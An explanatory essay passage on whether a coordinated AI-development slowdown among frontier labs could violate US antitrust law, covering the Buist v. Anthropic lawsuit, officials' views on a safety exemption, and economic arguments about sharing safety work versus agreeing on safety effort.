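Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat "naked" agreements on price or output as illegal per se, meaning they condemn them without examining their effects. They judge legitimate collaborations under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, because competitors would be limiting the quantity,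 quality or pace of what they produce. If the court considered the agreement naked, a safety justification would probably not save it. A promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable would look very different to a court.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that the society could not defend its ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

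An agreement about safety effort may also be unlawful. Roger Alford, a former official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, has warned that a pact to withhold safety measures could legally count as fixing quality. The European car-emissions decision was based on a similar idea.

The subscribers' lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, challenges the coordinated slowdown, claiming that the agreement would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* explains that they do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety. They say that the coordination began months before Amodei's essay, and cite the employees' statement, which mentions "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

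Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and public support for an essay may not be enough. Altman's remark is also ambiguous, because he was talking about starting work to give the public confidence in safety, which a company can do alone. Google's later releases, if reported correctly, would also help the defence. The court had apparently not ruled by mid-October.

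Current and former competition officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the combination to keep out competitors. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thought existing law sufficient, but offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of that division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

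Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei's essay as asking for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Companies could often hold safety conversations under existing law, but a coordinated slowdown carries the greatest legal risk.

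### The case for and against an exemption

Supporters of an exemption can cite *Buist* itself. Officials may promise not to prosecute, but private plaintiffs can still sue, and agency guidance does not bind the courts. A company that fears a lawsuit may avoid even useful cooperation. Since a pace agreement needs several competitors to succeed, one company's fear of being sued could be enough to prevent it.

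In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One noted that industry groups have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies are competent to weigh harm to competition against other benefits, and preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one was open to an exemption, worried that explicit coordination would otherwise lead down a slippery slope.

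Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. In the linear model, a capability cap can raise profits and hurt buyers even when it increases safety, which gives their suspicion some support. But the result does not show that the companies are insincere, because they would also gain from avoiding a shared disaster.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. The Justice Department was considering broader guidance in September but had apparently issued none by 17 November, when the Chamber's experts were still recommending such guidance.

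### When the legal preference is the better one

Courts and agencies tend to accept joint safety work more readily than joint limits on output. Schinkel and Spiegel rank the two the other way, and their ranking is the better guide when customers pay for safety, rivals benefit little from a firm's safety work, and a release agreement would reward the safer product.

The legal preference is better where spillovers are large. It is also better for preventing accidents that would ruin every firm, unless price competition has removed most of the firms' profit. Much of the work Amodei is concerned with, such as alignment methods and the control of dangerous models, seems to fall into one of these two cases, although nobody has measured the spillover or the shared loss.

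The law also distinguishes sharing safety work from agreeing on a level of safety effort, a difference the four arrangements obscure. Competitors can share test methods, report vulnerabilities to each other and pay for joint research without agreeing on how much safety each will provide. In the linear model, sharing makes differentiated products safer even when each firm spends less. The agreement on effort is the part that can go wrong, and it is also the most likely to attract a charge of fixing quality.

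Legislation would avoid the need for an agreement and could cover companies such as Google whether or not they cooperated, but it would depend entirely on the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it. He also fears that large laboratories could shut out newcomers through rules that only they can afford to follow. thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that risk reports and audits will be effective, because a company that does not share their purpose could satisfy the wording and change little. A pace limit raises the same doubt, because a regulator can more easily verify that a training run started six weeks late than that the company spent those weeks on safety.
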